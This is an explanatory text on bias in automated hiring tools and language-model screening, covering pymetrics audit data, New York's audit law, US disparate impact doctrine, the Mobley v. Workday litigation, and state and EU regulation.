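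Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this kind of masking in the records of pymetrics, which screened applicants for other employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. Because the label was whether someone already had the job, a model could reproduce any bias that had shaped the existing staff. The model recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or higher. On average, 41.8 percent of applications scored below that threshold,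 and the researchers count these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions analysed | Share of those positions with adverse impact on the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
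| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio passes the 0.8 threshold, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported in an earlier analysis. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 82 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 47 on Asian applicants. They counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, 17.6 percent of positions would count as having adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5 percent on Asian applicants.

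These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9 percent of that group's total, and 115,317 from Asian applicants, or 14.7 percent of theirs. Nearly a third of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group for each of these positions, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

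This happened even though the games contain no names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact. A model that meets this constraint on its training data may still have an adverse impact among the people who apply.

The study shows that a reassuring pooled ratio is very weak evidence about any particular job. Bommasani and colleagues could not establish whether the models undervalued a group or the applicant pools differed, because they had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. About 62 percent of applicants also did not report belonging to any of the four groups.

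### Applicants rejected everywhere

Because the records link each person's applications across employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also count applicants whom every model rejected. They made up 10 percent of those who applied to four positions and 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If rejections had been independent, with a rate of 41.8 percent at each position, only about 3 percent of applicants to four positions would have been rejected from all four. The observed figures were also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

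This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a weak performance for one employer also counted in her applications to others. Employers also shared some models, 42 of which served positions at more than one company.

For comparison, the researchers examined Kline and colleagues' correspondence study and found that its rejections were consistent with employers deciding independently. They suggest that the excess may be distinctive of screening by a single supplier. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applicants in that study were equally good by design, so employers had little to agree about except the details that Kline and colleagues varied. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones.

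Pymetrics then scored a random sample of applicants on 495 models, whether or not they had applied to those jobs. Each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

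Language models from different companies can also agree, because their developers use similar data and training methods. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to call back. The researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age and presented every pair in both orders.

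A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If the models' preferences had been independent coin tosses, about 1 percent of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6 percent with the base models and 17.3 percent with the post-trained ones. Most of the increase seems to reflect shared judgements of merit, since differences in skills, job titles and degrees explained more of the post-trained models' choices than of the base models'. The models' biases also became more alike, but by much less.

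The post-trained models tended to favour Black, female and younger candidates. The most consistent change from the base models was in the penalty for being older, which grew in eight of the ten models and by 3.6 percentage points on average across all ten. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones. Across all combinations of race, sex and age, they excluded between 12.2 and 21.7 percent of candidates, compared with 2.9 to 8.3 percent for the base models. The gap between the most and least excluded groups therefore widened in percentage points, but the ratio of their exclusion rates fell.

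Bone and colleagues used short, artificial profiles and fairly small models, and their excluded candidates lost to one particular rival, not to a whole field of applicants, so the size of the effect could be quite different in real hiring. But an auditor who tested one model at a time, for race and sex only, would have missed both the agreement between models and the group it hurt most.

### Why a shared discount is different

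Suppose a discount cuts a good applicant's chance of passing each screening from 40 to 30 percent, and she applies to ten employers. The employers may use ten recruiters who decide independently, or they may share one tool that gives the same result for all ten applications.

| | Average number of passes | Chance of no passes, independent recruiters | Chance of no passes, shared tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
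| No discount | 4 | 0.6% | 60% |
| Discount | 3 | 2.8% | 70% |

The average loss is one pass in both cases. With independent recruiters, nearly everyone loses a little, while with a shared tool most applicants lose nothing and an extra tenth lose every chance they had. An auditor at any one employer would see selection rates of 40 and 30 percent in both cases.

Kline and colleagues found that human bias also varies from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one company ignores may be judged fairly by another. She loses that chance if every firm buys a tool that marks her down in the same way.

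A tool with a fixed pass mark never passes applicants who score below it, however many employers use it. In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, a group could gain when institutions used similar criteria, because the second institution worked down the list to fill its places. A shared tool does have the advantage that a single repair helps applicants at every employer that uses it.

### New York City's audit law

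New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial tools, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

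The audit consists of selection-rate ratios, which the city calls impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require auditors to swap names, follow up on performance, calculate error rates or check labels, and it does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, and according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, employers need not take any specific action whatever the audit shows, though other discrimination laws still apply. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) also allows auditors to pool data from several employers and different types of job, the practice that hid the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.

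For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10 and averages of 70 and 68. At the median, 54 and 46 percent pass, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the rates are 11.7 and 8.2 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.70. If a tool's scores were right on average but noisier for one group, the ratio at the median would be 1 even if the groups' selection rates near the top were very different.

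Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for the published results and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Some audits used artificial test data, including applicant scores that the auditor had produced with a random number generator.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and DCWP does not let auditors infer it. The researchers therefore calculated the highest and lowest ratios that the missing data would allow. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50 percent of the most-selected group, so the reported ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown group all belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. On this extreme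 assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones, the figure is 28 percent.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers a selection tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that, in practice, companies decide for themselves whether this describes them. Many employers publish no audit, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are breaking the law.

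In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent of them never reached DCWP. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

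### Which audit finds which bias?

The table assumes that the auditor has enough data for each method and compares later performance among people with equal scores.

| Source of the gap | Selection-rate ratio | Name-swap test | Later performance | Error rates by group | Label check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool reacts to names | Finds it if pools are alike | Finds it | Finds it if the performance measure is fair | Finds it if the labels are fair | Misses it |
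| Discounted labels, learned through proxies | Finds it if pools are alike | Misses it | Finds it if the performance measure is fair | Misses it if the same labels define the errors | Finds it |
| Biased feature, such as a reference | Finds it if pools are alike | Misses it | Finds it if the performance measure is fair | Finds it if the labels are fair | Misses it |
| Noisier scores for one group | Depends on the pass mark | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the labels are fair | Misses it |
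| Different pools, unbiased tool | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm if scores are precise | Possible false alarm | No alarm |

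## How does the law treat unintended discrimination?

An audit can show that a tool rejects one group more often than another, but it rarely shows that anyone intended this. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on job discrimination, allows two kinds of claim, only one of which depends on the employer's motives. In a disparate treatment claim, an applicant argues that the employer treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. In a disparate impact claim, she argues that a neutral practice harms her group without sufficient justification.

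### Implicit bias and intent

The Supreme Court said in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) that proof of a discriminatory motive is critical to a disparate treatment claim, although courts can sometimes infer it from differences in treatment. Employers seldom admit to such a motive, so courts usually follow three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant first shows that she was qualified and that the employer turned her down and kept looking. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and the applicant has to show that this reason is a pretext.

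Implicit bias fits badly into the last step. A recruiter who sincerely believes he rejected a woman for her thin experience isn't lying, even if he would have overlooked the same weakness in a man's CV. Many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason. Others have been more flexible. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a racially biased evaluation can break the law whether the supervisor acted consciously or on unthinking stereotypes. This is a reasonable reading of Title VII, which forbids rejecting someone "because of" race and does not explicitly require the employer to be aware of it. But the applicant still has to prove that race changed the decision in her own case, and a manager's IAT score predicts behaviour far too weakly to prove that.

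A disparate impact claim avoids the problem because it does not require proof of the employer's intent. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a North Carolina power station that had confined Black workers to its worst-paid department. When Title VII took effect, the company opened the other departments but required a high school diploma or passing scores on two general aptitude tests. About 34 percent of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men, and employees with neither the diploma nor the test scores were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company because "absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem employment procedures" that exclude a group and are unrelated to the job.

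Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 as a three-step test. An applicant who challenges the tool in the audit example, which accepts half of the comparison group and a fifth of the affected group, first has to show that the tool causes the gap. The employer can then defend the tool as job-related and consistent with business necessity, usually with evidence that its scores predict performance. Biased performance ratings can make the tool look more valid than it is. Even if the defence succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller impact. The exploring model that Li and colleagues tested might qualify as an alternative to screening by recruiters, if that were the practice being challenged, because they estimated that it chose more Black and Hispanic applicants and more people whom the company would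 hire.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court extended disparate impact to subjective decisions, such as a supervisor's choice of whom to promote. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave "subconscious stereotypes and prejudices" as one reason. This is about as close as the Court has come to adopting the idea of implicit bias.

Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so winning a disparate impact case brings less money. University applicants have even less protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers institutions that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't use it to sue over disparate impact.

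Psychologists' testimony about implicit bias can also have no obvious use in a discrimination case. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), older workers who had lost their jobs wanted Greenwald, the IAT's co-creator, to testify. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, partly because a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. State of mind does matter in disparate treatment cases, but implicit bias is hard to prove in them.

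### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

The largest attempt to base a case on unconscious bias was *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), a claim about pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Women held roughly 70 percent of the company's hourly jobs and 33 percent of its management jobs. Wal-Mart had a written policy against discrimination and left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers. To sue as a class, the women had to show that their claims raised a common question whose answer would help settle all of them at once.

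To link the stores, the plaintiffs relied on testimony from William Bielby, a sociologist, who said that Wal-Mart's strong corporate culture made it vulnerable to gender bias. Bielby conceded that he could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5 percent or 95 percent of decisions. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, concluded that Bielby's testimony therefore could not link the stores. Scalia thought that leaving decisions to managers was the opposite of a uniform practice, and that without some "glue" holding together the reasons for millions of decisions, no single answer could explain why each woman had lost out. He said that either a biased test that the company used for everyone or significant proof of a general policy of discrimination could have supplied that glue.

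Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters on this point, replied that managers "may be prey to biases of which they are unaware", and that giving them unchecked discretion could itself be the common practice. She illustrated this with Goldin and Rouse's orchestra study.

The majority in Wal-Mart v. Dukes was right about the testimony, because general research on stereotyping can't show how often stereotypes changed decisions at one company. Later evidence on IAT scores would not have shown this either. Whether the women needed to show it to proceed as a class is a separate question. If Wal-Mart's culture had led every manager to underrate women to much the same degree, the managers' discretion would have had a common effect, and statistics from the stores could have tested for it. The theory that bias belongs to settings rather than individuals would have helped the women's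 case, but it still lacks good evidence from workplaces.

### The Harvard case

In the case against Harvard, the judge treated implicit bias as a possible innocent explanation for a racial gap in admissions ratings. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, argued that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants. Part of its evidence was that admissions officers gave them lower "personal" ratings for qualities such as kindness and courage. After a trial, Judge Allison Burroughs found in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated. She thought the gap might partly reflect the letters that teachers and counsellors wrote, and that implicit bias among admissions officers was another possibility, though she had no direct evidence of it. She suggested that Harvard could improve its process by giving admissions officers implicit bias training and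 telling them about any significant racial disparities in their ratings.

Her reasoning shows how the concept of implicit bias can help a defendant. An unexplained gap is normally evidence of intent, but it is weaker evidence if the judge thinks well-meaning people might have produced it without realizing it, even though the harm to rejected applicants is the same.

The Supreme Court reversed the result in 2023, holding that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by openly considering race in favour of some applicants. It reasoned that their goals were too vague for a court to measure, that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end point, and that when places are limited, an advantage for one group is a disadvantage for another. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life. The Court did not decide whether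 the personal ratings were biased, unconsciously or otherwise.

### Can an employer put a representation constraint in its software?

A representation constraint takes account of group membership by design, so American law is likely to treat it as disparate treatment even if it improves the quality of a shortlist. After the Harvard ruling, a university can't reserve a minimum share of places by race. The Court did not interpret Title VII, which covers employers, in that case, but since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, according to race or sex. Multiplying affected-group candidates' test scores by β, the obvious correction in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, would break this rule even if the estimate of β were perfect.

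*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) further limited employers' options. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

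Two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, let employers adopt temporary plans to correct plain imbalances in jobs that had long excluded a group. The Court has not overruled them, but relying on them now would be risky. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously confirmed that members of majority groups can sue on the same terms as anyone else. In March 2025, the EEOC issued guidance that it may be unlawful to put people on a candidate slate, or leave them off, because of race or sex. That covers many corporate versions of the Rooney Rule, even though they reserve interviews rather than jobs.

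In the models, a constraint is justified because it offsets an evaluator's bias. A court would want proof of that bias, and implicit bias is hard to prove. Employers face less legal risk if they change the process for everyone, for example by choosing a better label, dropping a feature that doesn't predict performance or collecting work samples. A federal appeals court took a similar view of admissions in 2023, when it upheld a policy at a selective public high school in Virginia that guaranteed places to the top students of each middle school without considering race. The legal risk of reweighting the training data falls somewhere in between, because reweighting uses group membership only in training. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that technique.

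### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give such cases low priority and directs the Attorney General and the EEOC to review those already under way. The EEOC then told its staff to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

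An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the 1991 provisions still bind employers, and workers can still sue. But workers have lost the support of the EEOC, which can demand records. That is a serious loss because applicants often don't know that software assessed them. Early in the lawsuit against Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, the EEOC supported the plaintiff and cited guidance on algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

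### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His CV lists a degree from Morehouse, one of the colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race to language models. He also alleges that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics assessments. Workday denies that its products discriminate.

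Mobley first had to establish that he could sue Workday, a supplier that had not employed or rejected anyone in its own name. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that this could cover Workday (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She wrote that if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin also considered a supplier that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would lack intent because it didn't know,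 so without agent liability nobody would be responsible for intentional discrimination.

However, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under binding precedent, awareness of an effect is not intent. The case therefore depends on disparate impact, the theory that the federal government has stopped enforcing.

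At that stage Lin had only to decide whether the allegations were plausible, and she gave weight to Mobley's long run of rejections. As evidence of bias, the run is ambiguous. Employers made more than 27 million offers on more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, figures that the plaintiffs take from a Workday witness, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance independently, someone who made 100 would get no offer about once in 2,700 times:

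(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

So chance alone is unlikely to explain an average applicant's repeated rejections. But applicants and jobs differ, and a shared tool could reject the same person repeatedly for reasons unrelated to race, age or health. Only a comparison between groups can show disparate impact.

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, but Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports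 the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in that period. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed with Workday's view (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal her ruling before the case ends (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A higher court could therefore still throw out the age claim after years of litigation.

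On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on another request to dismiss parts of the case. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software can infer illness from proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Under California law, an agent such as Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

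In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring class actions as well. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday contends there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

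### Is one tool a common practice?

The dispute over group treatment repeats the one in *Dukes*, with software in place of store managers. Lin's 2025 order quotes the Supreme Court's example of a claim that a whole class could share, a biased test that an employer gives to every applicant. A ranking model resembles that test much more than it resembles thousands of managers using their discretion, because it applies the same formula each time. That consistency makes a biased model more dangerous than a biased recruiter, but also easier to sue over, since an expert can examine it once for everybody.

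Workday argues that there is no single test. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up, and that recruiters make the decisions. Workday also says that, in the plaintiffs' own declarations, applicants were rejected or heard nothing back from both the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

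That last comparison helps Workday less than it might seem to. Most applications fail at every employer, so a tool could lower older applicants' chances considerably and their accounts would still consist mostly of rejections. But the numbers do weaken the plaintiffs' case in another way. They suggest that fewer than one in five of these employers used the features at all, and an applicant whom no Workday feature scored has no claim against its AI.

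The 2025 order also applied a lower standard than the plaintiffs now face, because Mobley needed only plausible allegations of a shared policy to send out notices. Lin will now look at the evidence, and the proposed class actions on race, sex, age and disability must meet the requirement that the women in *Dukes* failed to meet. The strongest group case would be limited to a single feature with similar settings.

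Analyzing narrow groups might also make bias easier to find. Lin wrote in 2025 that a unified policy can be unlawful because of its net effect, even if some employers show no disparity. But pooling can hide adverse impact, as it did in the pymetrics records, so plaintiffs who rely on one overall figure could lose a case they would have won by analyzing each job separately.

### State laws

States have become more important as federal agencies have pulled back. In California, regulations in force since October 1, 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated decision systems. They also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years and treat testing for bias, or a lack of testing, as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Illinois has gone further with a statute that, since January 1, 2026, has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if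 it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Employers there also may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions.

Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. This is a simpler answer to the problem of delegated decisions than Lin's reading of the word "agent".

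Colorado, by contrast, has narrowed its law on algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 version would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. Legislators delayed it until June 30, 2026 and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a law that starts on January 1, 2027 and focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering a human review. A December 2025 executive order against state AI laws had singled out the original law, on the theory that avoiding disparate impact might force models to give false results. That objection holds only where a gap in scores reflects a real difference rather than biased labels, which is the hardest question for an audit to settle.

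### The European Union

European equality law has long covered "indirect discrimination", its counterpart to disparate impact, which requires no intent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, inform promotions or dismissals, decide admission to education or grade students. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight and tell candidates that the system is being used. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety uses.

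The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could help European auditors avoid some of the data gaps that undermined New York's audits.

European courts allow employers more freedom to use shortlist rules than American courts do. In *Badeck* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule, similar to a Rooney Rule, that guaranteed qualified women interviews for public jobs where women were under-represented. A few months later, in *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a Swedish rule that gave professorships to sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men. The distinction depends on a selection board judging who is better qualified, and a board with a β above 1 would sometimes judge wrongly.
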